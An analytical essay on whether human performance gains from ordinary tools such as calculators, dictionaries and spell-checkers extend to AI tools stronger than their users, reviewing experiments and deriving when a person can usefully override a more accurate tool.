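# Do the gains people get from dictionaries, calculators and software carry over to tools more intelligent than their users?

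## The claim, and what would count as a test of it

People do better at many mental tasks with tools than without them. A dictionary helps with a vocabulary test, a calculator with arithmetic, and a search engine with almost any question of fact. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022) claim more generally that a group of people with internet-connected computers can outdo any single person at "pretty much any intelligence feat", including IQ exams. This is part of their argument that people with AI tools can compete with AI systems that have long-term goals.

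This question matters for AI risk because many fears about AI involve a loss of control, in which systems more capable than people act against human interests and nobody can stop them. If the gains from ordinary tools carry over to AI tools, such a system would face people helped by AI, who would be much harder to overpower than people alone.

The remark compares many people with computers to one person without one, so it changes both the number of people and whether they have the tool. Even without computers, a group of a hundred people would beat most of its own members at a general knowledge quiz. To find out what the tool adds, a researcher has to hold the number of people fixed and give the same test to the same person (or to similar people, assigned at random) with and without the tool. That comparison still doesn't show how well the tool would have done on its own.

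### Three scores

A full test therefore needs three scores on the same task: H for a person working without the tool under study, T for the tool alone, and J for the joint result of the person and the tool working together (the human-tool system).

Augmentation means that J is higher than H, so the person does better with the tool than without it. Complementarity, which some researchers call synergy, means that J is higher than both H and T, so the person and the tool do better together than either does alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) defines it as the final decision having a higher probability of being correct than both the human's own judgment and the AI's. A stronger tool is one for which T is higher than H on the task in question.

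The scores below are invented, out of 100, and show how the two measures come apart.

| Invented case | Human alone (H) | Tool alone (T) | Both together (J) | Augmentation | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator in a physics exam | 60 | 0 | 75 | Yes | Yes |
| Stronger tool; user sometimes rejects its right answers | 60 | 90 | 80 | Yes | No |
| Stronger tool; user copies every answer | 60 | 90 | 90 | Yes | No |
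| Stronger tool; user catches some of its errors | 60 | 90 | 94 | Yes | Yes |

A calculator scores zero on its own because it cannot read the exam paper. Any study that finds augmentation with such a tool has therefore also found complementarity, without having to measure the tool alone. This is probably why the difference between the two is easy to miss when the examples are dictionaries and calculators.

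With a stronger tool it cannot be skipped. The gain from the tool splits into two parts:

J − H = (T − H) + (J − T)

The term T − H is what the person would gain by handing over the whole job, and J − T is what the person then adds or takes away. When the user rejects some right answers, the 20-point gain is the 30 points from the tool less the 10 the user loses. The user who copies everything gains 30 points, all from the tool. As a tool improves, T − H grows, so augmentation can keep rising while the person's contribution falls to zero or below. A large gain over unaided people is therefore weak evidence that people are keeping pace with AI. A person with an AI tool has an edge on a task over an AI as capable as the tool working alone only if J is higher than T.

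Most experiments do not report how well the AI does alone, which is needed to check this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, and only 171 of the comparisons included a score for the AI alone. Across the full set, people with AI beat people without it by an average of 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by the usual convention. In the 171, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the human or the AI working alone, whichever was better. The gain over the unaided human was also larger where the AI was the stronger of the two, as expected from the sum above. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the 171 may not be typical, because experiments that measure the AI alone may differ systematically from those that do not.

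In an earlier analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), the same three researchers observed that many studies look only for augmentation, while people who talk about the promise of human-AI teams mostly mean complementarity. They reasoned that without complementarity, one would simply use the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Researchers apparently cannot work out J from H and T, so they have to measure it by testing the person and the tool together. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports results from Riedl and Weidmann, who used item response theory, which estimates ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers across questions of varying difficulty. They found that a person's ability alone and the same person's ability with an AI are statistically distinct traits.

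Complementarity has its own weaknesses as a measure. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that it is relative, so an unskilled person and an inaccurate AI can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone, even if their joint performance is poor. Researchers can compute it only once they know the right answers, so it can't help a doctor decide whether to trust the AI about a current patient. It also ignores the time and effort spent. A pair that beats the AI by half a point after an hour of careful checking counts the same as a pair that halves the errors in a minute.

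### What "more intelligent than its user" can mean

A ten-dollar calculator does sums faster than any human can, as Barak and Edelman note at the start of their essay, and this has not led anyone to fear calculators. So if the question is what happens when a tool exceeds its user's intelligence, we need to be clear about "exceeds", which can mean at least three things.

A tool may be better than its user at one step of a task. In the physics exam, the calculator does the long division, but it can't answer the question without the student, who reads it, chooses the formula and notices when an answer is implausible, such as a car weighing four grams.

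A tool may also be stronger than its user on the whole task, as chess programs are, and this is what "stronger tool" means here. Barak and Edelman draw this distinction when they write that people now seem "entirely 'unnecessary'" in chess and Go, unlike in numerical computation. Where the task begins and ends is partly a matter of choice, so a calculator is also a stronger tool if the task is a test made up only of sums.

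"Stronger" here means better on average. A diagnostic program that raises fewer false alarms than a doctor can be right more often overall and still miss more of the patients who are ill. Campagner and colleagues distinguish this average advantage from a stricter condition, taken from the psychologist Paul Meehl, that the program must do better both at recognising the disease and at ruling it out. If a tool has only the average advantage, its user may still be the better judge of one kind of case.

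The most demanding meaning is a generally stronger tool, one that is stronger than its user on nearly all cognitive tasks, including planning and judging results. The statistician I. J. Good described a similar machine in 1965, which he called an ultraintelligent machine, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later defined superintelligence in similar terms. Such a tool differs in kind from a chess program, because a chess player is still better than the program at everything around the game, such as deciding what to study or noticing that the program has crashed. With a generally stronger tool, those jobs go to the tool too. The evidence about dictionaries and calculators mostly concerns tools that are stronger on one step, and extending it to a tool that can do the student's part of the exam requires further argument.

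All of this assumes that we can say which of two minds is more capable, and some philosophers doubt that there is a general answer. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) treats intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Goals and environments vary enormously, and a mind can do well in some cases and badly in others. Giving each mind a single score means choosing which kinds of task to include and how much each one counts, and other choices that are about as reasonable would rank the same minds differently. The paper calls AI "strange intelligence" because its pattern of strengths and failures is unlike the human one, and it sometimes produces superhuman results and odd blunders in the same field.

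IQ tests are one of their examples. Language models can score above the human average on them, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this establishes human-level general intelligence. Skill at such puzzles may go along with other abilities in people, but there is no reason to assume that it does in a machine. The same caution applies to a person who uses a laptop to score very highly on an IQ test. The laptop may account for much of the score, in which case the usual inference from the score to the person's other abilities no longer holds.

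I think the argument that there is no single scale of intelligence is right, but it does not settle the question here. If one system beats another at every task on the list, it comes out ahead however the tasks are weighted. The lack of a single scale therefore does not rule out one system outmatching another at everything.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some strengths for as long as human and machine architectures differ, and they mention everyday visual scenes and manual dexterity. If they are right, people will still be able to add something to even a very capable tool on some tasks. This is a forecast, however, and they also describe how people revise the benchmarks for human-level intelligence each time a machine reaches one.

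### With the tool, and after it

A person may do better while using a tool, or may become better at the task from having used it. Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, call these effects *with* a technology and effects *of* a technology. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* gives the example of a metronome, which can help a pianist keep time while it ticks but may not improve the pianist's timing without it a week later. Salomon and colleagues argued that both effects depend on how mindfully the person engages with the tool.

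An experiment can separate the joint score of person and tool from the person's own remaining ability if it tests people again without the tool. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a study in which people solve logic puzzles alone, then with an AI they can ask for help, then alone again. The researchers counted how many of six objects each person put in the right place. They also recorded what share of the time spent on a puzzle passed before the person first asked the AI for help. The middle phase gives the joint score, and comparing the last phase with the first shows what ability remains.

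Tim Wu, a legal scholar, proposed a thought experiment that depends on this difference. A visitor from 1914 questions a woman behind a curtain, not knowing that she has a phone. She recites any passage of Shakespeare, does hard sums in seconds and speaks many languages, so the visitor concludes that humanity has become superintelligent. The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, published a scornful reply arguing that the illusion would collapse if the visitor asked whether she had presented the arguments fairly, or why she had left out the better passages in Aquinas. One reader added that cars have not made us faster than our ancestors.

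The objection about follow-up questions is weaker now that an AI model on the same phone can discuss Aquinas at length. But this makes the visitor's mistake worse. The woman may just be reading out the phone's answers, and he couldn't tell from what he hears through the curtain. He knows how well the woman and the phone do together, but not how well either does alone.

For the question of control, people's performance with the tool is what matters as long as they can rely on having it. If they can't, for example because they have come to distrust the tool itself, the ability they have left after using it matters.

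### From the intelligence amplifier to "IQ-plus"

People have hoped to raise human intelligence with machines for about as long as computers have existed. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) started with physical power. A workman's muscles supply perhaps a tenth of a horsepower, but he may control a thousand, because the coal he shovels releases far more energy than he spends. By Ashby's analogy, an amplifier with the same ratio would give a brain-worker an IQ of a million.

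Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, took intelligence to be the power of appropriate selection. Picking the right answer is harder than producing possible ones, which even a kaleidoscope can do. A small selection can set off a larger one. Suppose a man knows two plumbers and decides to ring Green, which takes one bit of selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which takes 15.6 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 50,000. In the same way, a person might specify a society with low unemployment and little violent crime, and leave a machine to search for the form of organisation that would produce it.

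Ashby's designer has a very small part in this scheme. He chooses the goal and builds the machine, which then searches without him. The output rises enormously, and almost all of the increase is T − H.

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, wanted a closer partnership between people and computers. A psychologist, he recorded his own working hours and estimated that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting figures. He admitted that one person was a poor sample. He thought computers could take over this preparatory work, while people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and evaluate the results.

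Licklider's paper, one of the founding papers on human-computer partnership, tied the benefits to a period in which the human was still the better judge, and he did not expect the partnership to last. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of what people then considered theirs alone, and he was willing to concede the distant future of thinking to them. But he expected a "fairly long interim" of joint work first. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about 15 years to benefit from the partnership, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

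*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) supplied much of the later vocabulary. Engelbart, an engineer, sorted capabilities into those a person exercises unaided, those an artifact exercises without human intervention, and composite ones that draw on both, a division close to the three scores above. He held that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of the person with tools, language, methods and training. He and his colleagues also tried the reverse of augmentation by tying a pencil to a brick, and found that they wrote more slowly and less precisely with it. He reasoned that if a worse tool makes thinking on paper harder, a better one might change what people can think through. In his example of a future architect, the computer is a "clerk" and the architect makes the design decisions.

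In January 1999 a mailing-list contributor, Skye Howard, wondered whether a person's "IQ-plus-computer" might be a fair measure of intelligence. The reply, *Re: Intelligence, IE, and SI* (1999), proposed an "IQ-plus" test designed for a person with a machine, and recalled early internet contests in which people raced to find answers with primitive search tools. Such a test yields J, which was nearly enough in 1999 because a search engine could not answer anything without a user.

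The idea has since returned as "centaur evaluations", which Haupt and Brynjolfsson called for in 2025, according to *UpBench* (2025). In these, people and AI systems solve tasks jointly and evaluators score the result. *CentaurEval* (2025) is a set of programming problems in this spirit, designed so that current AI models could not work out the full specification on their own, with tedious parts that would make doing everything by hand hopelessly slow. Such a test may well show who is good at working with AI, but it cannot show how often ordinary work needs both partners, because its designers chose problems that do.

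## Tests taken with and without ordinary tools

A calculator, a dictionary or a search engine can do very little of a test on its own, so it is enough here to compare people's scores with and without the tool. Researchers have made that comparison since pocket calculators reached schools in the 1970s. On average, people score higher with the tool, but the gain varies widely with the tool, the test and the user, and sometimes there is none.

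### Calculators

Many parents and teachers feared that children with calculators would stop learning arithmetic, so most early experiments were about teaching. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, a 1980 review of 34 studies, describes the usual design. Some classes used calculators in mathematics lessons and others did not, and the researchers tested everyone before and after. The calculator classes did better at computation, especially if they could use calculators in the final test, but they showed little sign of understanding the mathematics better.

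Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, pooled 529 effect sizes from 79 reports on calculator use by schoolchildren of all ages. Each effect size measures the difference in achievement or attitude between a calculator group and a comparison group. Hembree and his supervisor, Donald Dessart, published the analysis in a journal two years later. Hembree separated tests that allowed calculators, which measure performance with the tool, from tests that did not. His results also differed with the students' general ability.

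| Students' ability | Calculator allowed in the test | Calculator not allowed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Better at computation and problem solving | No benefit |
| Average | Better at computation and problem solving | Better at both, except in Grade 4 |
| High | No change in computation; moderately better at problem solving | No benefit |

Using a calculator did not improve the strongest students' computation, presumably because they already got most of the sums right. It did improve their problem solving, where arithmetic is only part of the work and a calculator frees some time and attention for the rest. The exception in the right-hand column is children of nine or ten, whose basic skills seemed to suffer from sustained calculator use. Hembree found no significant effect on students' grasp of mathematical concepts at any age.

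Ellington (2003) combined the results of 54 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators on Students' Achievement and Attitude Levels in Precollege Mathematics Classes*. Students improved at computation and problem solving when they used calculators in both lessons and tests. When tests excluded calculators, the results were mixed, but using calculators in lessons did not hold back students' skills.

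These averages are good evidence that calculators help in school mathematics, but they do not isolate the effect of having one during the test, because the calculator classes had usually also had different lessons for weeks or months. An experiment would better isolate that effect if it taught all the students in the same way and gave half of them calculators for the exam.

Nurses have to work out drug doses, and an error can kill, so nursing schools have tested students with and without calculators. *Medication dosage calculation among nursing students*, a literature review, covers three such comparisons. In a randomised trial by Grugnetti and colleagues, the calculator group did slightly better overall, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078), and the calculator did not help with the conceptual problems. Shockley and colleagues found that students with calculators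 made fewer arithmetic errors but more conceptual ones. A replication with first-semester students found no significant difference.

An invented example shows the difference between setting up a calculation wrongly and making an arithmetic error. A doctor orders 300 mg of a drug that comes as a liquid with 120 mg in every 5 ml. The right volume is 300 ÷ 120 × 5, or 12.5 ml. A student who turns the fraction upside down will get 2 ml, and a calculator will work out the wrong calculation as accurately as the right one. It is less clear why students with calculators should make more of these setup mistakes. Perhaps some start pressing keys before they have thought about which number to divide by which.

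### Dictionaries

A dictionary helps on a vocabulary test because it contains the answer to every question. Most people use dictionaries for reading, though, and researchers have had trouble finding a gain there.

Bensoussan, Sim and Weiss (1984), in *The effect of dictionary usage on EFL test performance*, studied students of English as a foreign language at Haifa University. Examiners there feared that dictionaries would help candidates too much, while many teachers wanted to allow them because people have dictionaries when they read in ordinary life. In a pilot study, 900 first-year students answered multiple-choice questions on ten passages, half of them with an English dictionary and half without. Their scores did not differ significantly. Next, 91 students took a three-hour test with an English dictionary, a bilingual one or none, and again the dictionaries made no difference. Two larger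 studies, of 670 and 740 students, let students choose and found little difference either.

Those last two studies are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because students who choose to bring a bilingual dictionary may be the ones who need it most. If so, a real benefit could merely bring them level with everyone else. The pilot does not have this problem, and Nesi and Meara got the same result when they repeated and extended the work in *How using dictionaries affects performance in multiple choice EFL tests* (1991). Their students scored no higher with a dictionary and took significantly longer to finish.

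The Haifa students' teachers had expected dictionaries to affect the scores. The dictionaries did not, perhaps partly because the questions seldom depended on a single word. In the study of 91 students, participants marked an average of 61 words they intended to look up in passages of 500 to 700 words. Those with dictionaries looked up about nine while answering the questions, so they could apparently answer many questions without knowing the other words.

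Looking a word up also takes some skill. In her doctoral thesis, Nesi attributed the lack of improvement to the test, the dictionaries and the words people chose to look up. Even with the right word and a good dictionary, the reader has to pick a meaning. Someone who looks up "bank" while reading about a flood will find both a place that keeps money and the side of a river, and has to understand the passage well enough to choose between them. A reader who hasn't followed the passage may choose wrongly and end up more confused.

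Later studies did find a benefit, mostly where the test or the tool suited the task better. Tono (1989) wrote a reading test for the purpose, and students with dictionaries did significantly better on it. *The Role of Consulting a Dictionary in Reading and Vocabulary Learning*, a review of research on second-language readers, concludes that people do best when they both look words up and work out meanings from context, although looking words up slows them down.

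The largest gain comes from a simpler tool, the gloss, which is a short note in the margin or on the screen that gives a word's meaning in that passage. Taylor, in *CALL-Based Versus Paper-Based Glosses*, pooled 32 studies of reading in a foreign language and found an average effect of 0.92 standard deviations for glosses on a computer, which is large by the usual convention and more than for glosses on paper. With a gloss, somebody who understands the passage has already chosen which words to explain and which meaning applies. Readers with a dictionary have to make both choices themselves, and they often choose wrongly.

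### Visual puzzles

Barak and Edelman mentioned IQ exams in particular when they made their claim about people with computers. A dictionary or a calculator is not much use in the best-known non-verbal IQ test, Raven's Progressive Matrices. Each puzzle is a grid of figures with one missing, and the test-taker has to work out the pattern's rule and pick the missing figure from eight options. But people can also get help from rearranging the problem itself, as when they sketch a diagram or shuffle Scrabble tiles to look for words.

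For *Intelligent problem-solvers externalize cognitive operations* (2019), Bocanegra and three colleagues built a version of Raven's test in which students could drag the figures around the screen with a mouse. Students sorted the figures into the grid, left one place in the bottom row empty, and then chose the figure that belonged there. The test had eleven puzzles, with up to four minutes for each. The researchers randomly assigned 495 Dutch university students to this version or the usual one, and compared their scores with their exam grades in first-year psychology courses.

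Scores on the drag-and-drop version predicted grades better, with a correlation of 0.43 against 0.18 for the ordinary test. In the second of the two groups, the difference between the correlations just missed significance (p = 0.054), and Bocanegra and his colleagues called for a larger replication. They suggested that university work also depends on skill at using one's surroundings to think, which the ordinary test doesn't measure.

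They then recorded every mouse movement by another 70 students. Better solvers tended to move several figures in a burst, stop, and then move several more. Neither the number of moves nor the time spent made a measurable difference to how many puzzles students solved. The researchers think the better solvers were going back and forth between the screen and their own thinking. A new arrangement brings out a pattern, which suggests an idea, and the next burst of moves tries it out.

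To measure this, the researchers looked at the pauses between moves and fitted them to a gamma distribution, in which the probability of a pause of length *t* is proportional to

t^(k − 1) × e^(−t/θ)

Here θ sets the time scale and k sets the shape. If each move came independently of the last, k would be 1 and long pauses would be rare. When k is below 1, there are many short pauses and a few very long ones, as happens when activity comes in bursts. The average student had a k of 0.29, and students who solved more puzzles had lower values.

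This does not show that being able to move the figures raises anyone's score. The main text of the paper does not compare average scores on the two versions, and the bursts may result from being good at the puzzles rather than cause it. Duncan and colleagues (2017), in *Complexity and compositionality in fluid intelligence*, came closer to testing whether an aid raises scores. They designed matrix puzzles that were very easy once split into parts, and found that people with low fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, still did badly. When the layout split the puzzles for them, they did far better. So an external aid can greatly raise scores on this kind of puzzle, at least if it takes over the step the person finds hardest.

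Bocanegra and his colleagues thought this use of the environment set people apart from machines. They observed that AI programs never printed out intermediate results to inspect them again. That was a fair description in 2019, but language models now routinely write out intermediate reasoning and check it before they answer.

### Searching the web

Anyone with a search engine can easily answer simple questions of fact. *GPQA* (Rein, Hou, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) is a set of 448 harder multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people with doctorates in those fields or working towards one. The title stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", and the researchers paid the writers bonuses for questions that other experts in the field could answer and outsiders could not.

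The outsiders had doctorates or doctoral training in a different field. They could use the whole web except for AI assistants, and spent more than half an hour on the average question. They got 34 per cent right, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing among the four options. Experts in the relevant field got 65 per cent, or 74 per cent after the researchers excluded mistakes that the experts later recognised.

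The researchers did not test the outsiders without the web, so how much searching contributed to their 34 per cent is unclear. Even with the web, they scored far below the experts. A physicist faced with a question about organic synthesis can look up every term in it and still not know which reaction matters, or fail to notice that a page describes a similar reaction under different conditions. The experts already have the knowledge to make these judgements. However, the questions were designed to be hard to answer by searching, and on ordinary questions the web may well bring an outsider much closer to an expert.

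AI models have since outscored both groups. GPT-4, the strongest model in the original paper, scored 39 per cent. By the end of 2025 the best models scored above 90 per cent on the "diamond" set, 198 of the questions that experts agreed on and most outsiders got wrong. Someone who knows no chemistry could now beat the chemists on these questions by copying a model's answers, and the whole gain would come from the tool.

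### When the tool is wrong

All of these tools were reliable at their own step, but a spelling and grammar checker misses some errors and underlines some correct phrases. In *Does Spell-Checking Software Need a Warning Label?*, Galletta, Durcikova and colleagues (2005) asked people to correct a business letter in Microsoft Word with the checker on or off. The letter contained errors the software caught, errors it missed, and correct passages it wrongly flagged.

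The software increased errors most among the students who needed it least. In early figures from 33 undergraduates, released in 2003, students with high verbal scores on the American college entrance test averaged 5 errors with the checker off and 16 with it on. Students with lower verbal scores went from about 12 errors to 17, so the two groups did almost equally badly with the checker on. The stronger writers evidently knew enough to correct most of the letter, since those without the software did so, but those who used it seem to have stopped looking for mistakes it had not marked and to have accepted some of its bad suggestions.

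The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included passages in the test letter that the software judged wrongly. We can therefore learn little from it about the checker's effect on ordinary writing, where most mistakes are simple typing errors that it catches. Modern checkers are also much better. But the study shows that people with a tool can do worse than similar people without it, even when the tool only makes suggestions and the user makes the final decision.

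Calculators almost never make mistakes of their own, so for *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) programmed an on-screen calculator to change some of its answers. In the first study, it added 15 per cent to those answers. College students used the calculator to solve problems, and the researchers looked for three signs of suspicion: reporting that something was wrong, replacing the calculator's answer with their own, and redoing the calculation. Very few students showed any of these signs.

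An error of 15 per cent is quite hard to notice. For 48 × 25, the right answer is 1,200 and the altered calculator would show 1,380. A student who checks by rounding to 50 × 25 gets 1,250, and might well accept 1,380. An answer that a car weighs four grams, as in the earlier example, is much easier to catch.

The students' trust in the calculator was also sensible in general, although it misled them here. When a real calculator gives a strange answer, the user has nearly always pressed a wrong key, and checking every result by hand would defeat the purpose of having one. But mistyped numbers are fairly common, and they produce wrong answers that look just as official as the ones these students saw. LaCour and colleagues were also interested in those errors, and the students' behaviour suggests that many go unnoticed unless the result is far from what the user expects.

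### What the successful cases have in common

In the cases where ordinary tools clearly help, they do one well-defined step that was holding the user back. A calculator divides, for example, and a gloss explains a word. The strongest students in the calculator studies did not get better at computation, and dictionaries made no difference to scores on tests that people could pass without knowing the words.

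The user also has to plan the rest of the work, such as deciding what to divide by what, which meaning of a word fits, or whether a web page is about the same reaction as the question. The nursing students' conceptual errors and the outsiders' low scores on *GPQA* both come from this part of the task. Sometimes another person does some of the planning in advance, as with the glosses and the puzzles that Duncan and colleagues had already split into parts. The tool did not work out what the user needed in either case.

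Finally, users can often notice a wrong result, either because it is obviously absurd or because they can do the step another way, if more slowly. This is the least dependable of these conditions, since the students with the altered calculator could have checked its answers and mostly did not. Failing to check usually does little harm with ordinary tools because they are so rarely wrong at their own step. Spelling checkers were wrong more often, and good writers did worse as a result.

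These conditions are an interpretation of a mixed set of experiments, and no single experiment has tested them together. They fit the main exceptions as well as the successes. The premise that people do better on tests with tools is therefore true on average, but not for every tool, user or test.

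## Theory: when a weaker partner can still add something

When a tool is better than its user at the whole task, it is less obvious what the user contributes. The user never has to score below the tool, though, because they can copy its answers. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* attributes many of the gains in experiments to the AI being more accurate than people, since participants could have improved by following its advice every time.

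A theorem in decision theory seems to show that a person could sometimes improve on the answer of a more intelligent tool. In 1967 I. J. Good, who had described the ultraintelligent machine two years earlier, proved that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish philosopher. Someone who looks at evidence can still do whatever they would have done without it, so they will change their decision only when they expect to gain. If the tool's answer is the starting point and the person's own knowledge is the extra evidence, a perfect reasoner would on average do at least as well as the tool, and better if their knowledge sometimes gave them good reason to change its answer.

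Both arguments assume that people know when to copy. A person who wrongly thinks they are the better judge will copy too little, while one who copies everything does no worse than the tool but adds nothing. To improve on a stronger tool's answers, the user has to override some of them, and some of those overrides may be mistakes.

### What an override costs

Suppose a person and a tool answer the same yes/no questions. The person alone gets a share h of them right and the tool gets a share t right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the person is no more likely to be wrong on a question the tool gets wrong than on any other. If h is 0.70 and t is 0.90, then 100 questions will on average divide like this:

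| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 63 | 7 |
| Person wrong | 27 | 3 |

They disagree on 34 questions. With only two possible answers, one of them must be right each time, and it is the person in 7 cases and the tool in 27. Let c be the share of the 7 in which the person overrides the tool and so corrects its error. Let f be the share of the 27 in which the person overrides it and spoils a right answer. Their joint accuracy is then

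J = t + c·h(1 − t) − f·t(1 − h)

Someone who always prefers their own answer has c and f both equal to 1 and scores 70, the same as without the tool. The best possible user catches all 7 errors, overrides no correct answers and scores 97. Overriding the tool raises the score only if c/f is greater than 27/7, or about 3.9, meaning that on questions where they disagree, the user must be nearly four times as likely to override the tool when it is wrong as when it is right.

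In general, the required ratio is the tool's odds of being right divided by the person's. Here the tool's odds are 9:1 and the person's are 7:3. The ratio grows quickly as the tool improves, because raising the tool's accuracy from 90% to 99% raises its odds from 9:1 to 99:1. The last column below follows one imaginary user, who is right 70% of the time alone, corrects 60% of the errors they could correct (c = 0.6) and spoils 10% of the right answers they disagree with (f = 0.1).

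| Tool alone | Most the person could add | c/f needed to break even | Joint score of this user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21 points | 1 | 80.5% |
| 90% | 7 points | 3.9 | 91.5% |
| 99% | 0.7 points | 42 | 96.5% |

This user is quite discerning, with a c/f of 6. They add 10.5 points to the weakest tool's score and 1.5 to the middle one's, but lower the best tool's score by about 2.5. Their joint score still rises with each row down the table.

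A sensible user who saw that the tool was nearly always right would override it less often, so both c and f would fall. But c/f also has to rise, which means saving overrides for cases where something is plainly wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the loss from overriding too often or too seldom from the loss from overriding in the wrong cases. With the 90% tool, the ideal number of overrides is 7 in 100. But a user who picks those 7 at random from the 34 disagreements will, on average, correct 1.4 errors, spoil 5.6 right answers and get about 86 right overall. This user's main problem is that they can't tell the tool's good answers from its bad ones, so telling them to trust it more or less would not help much.

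### When both are wrong about the same things

People and tools often find the same questions hard, so their errors are rarely independent. Error correlation is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when both are wrong on exactly the same questions. With the 70% person and the 90% tool, a correlation of 0.3 cuts the number of tool errors the person could correct from 7 in 100 to about 3, and raises the break-even ratio from 3.9 to about 8. At a correlation of 0.51, the person is wrong on every question the tool gets wrong, so they cannot correct any of its errors. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) similarly finds that, for any rule that combines two answers using each side's confidence, the possible gain shrinks and eventually disappears as errors overlap more.

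In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured these quantities on 3,957 questions like those that overseers of AI have to answer, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. They chose tasks on which people and AI both make mistakes. Panels of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, 65.3%. Only the panel was right on 12.7% of the questions, and only the model on 15.5%. If their errors had been independent, only the panel would have been right on about 22%, so shared mistakes removed over two-fifths of what the people could have added.

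Even so, someone who always knew which side to believe would have scored 78%. Shi and colleagues tried to get some of this gain with rules that chose between the two answers, mostly by how confident each side was. Across 260 set-ups, even the best rule for each set-up scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a model that beat people by about 19 points. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and combining their answers added 0.4 points to the model's score. The model was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence was a poor guide to when people should step in.

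Showing people the tool's answer can itself raise the correlation. In the study by Shi and colleagues, panels without help were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, while panels that saw its three most likely answers were right on only 20.6%. The design cannot establish that the help caused the drop, but one possible explanation is that people found the model's wrong answers persuasive. The override formula assumes that seeing the tool's answer doesn't change the person's own, so it is too optimistic if seeing that answer makes people less likely to find the right one.

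One way to avoid this is to have people answer first. In the "hybrid confirmation tree" of Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), a person and an AI decide separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. If errors are independent, two people who are each right 85% of the time will score about 95% with a tool that is right 90% of the time. Two people who are each right 70% of the time will score about 87% with the same tool, so they would do better to copy its answers. The tie-breaker's c/f is the odds that they are right, which are 2.3 at 70% accuracy, below the 3.9 they need. Berger and colleagues also find that the scheme can beat both people and machine by the most when their accuracies are similar, and cannot beat both when their decisions are highly correlated.

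Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) studied the same two factors in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They had 145 people and several neural networks sort 4,800 distorted photographs into 16 categories, then used a statistical model to combine the answers and confidence of two people, two networks, or one of each. The correlation within mixed pairs was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people or two networks. This lower correlation made the mixed pair the best of the three in many cases, but only within a fairly narrow band where the person and the network were about equally accurate. In their theory, the band would be wider, but still limited, if people's and networks' answers were uncorrelated.

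The comparison with a pair of machines matters because the realistic alternative to a person with an AI is often two different AIs that check each other. So far the person has an advantage, because people's errors are less correlated with a model's. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Google's Gemini's. People may therefore be worth adding even when they are no more accurate than a second AI, as long as somebody can work out when to believe them.

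### Knowing something the tool does not

The person in the override formula knows only how the question looks to them. But a doctor may know that a nurse mixed up two blood samples, or may have noticed that a patient winced at a touch. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) treats such extra information as a possible source of complementarity in general. The information gives the person a reason to override the AI in particular cases, so c can be well above zero while f stays near zero. A doctor who is a much worse diagnostician than the AI overall can still improve on its diagnosis by reporting the mix-up.

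*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much a second source can add. A disease affects one person in a thousand. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If only one of them is consulted and flags a patient, the patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill, which is too low to justify a risky treatment. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83%.

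If the doctor and the AI have both looked at the same X-ray and nothing else, the second flag adds much less. A doctor who still treats it as an independent opinion will be far too confident. This mistake, called correlation neglect, is central to Amin and colleagues' model.

In the model, the value of information is how much it would reduce a decision-maker's expected error if they used it perfectly. An AI's value to a particular person is therefore the value of everything the two know together minus the value of what the person already knew. The person's actual gain is the AI's value minus a penalty for using its answer badly. If the penalty is larger than that value, the person does worse with the AI than without it, even though its answer contained useful information.

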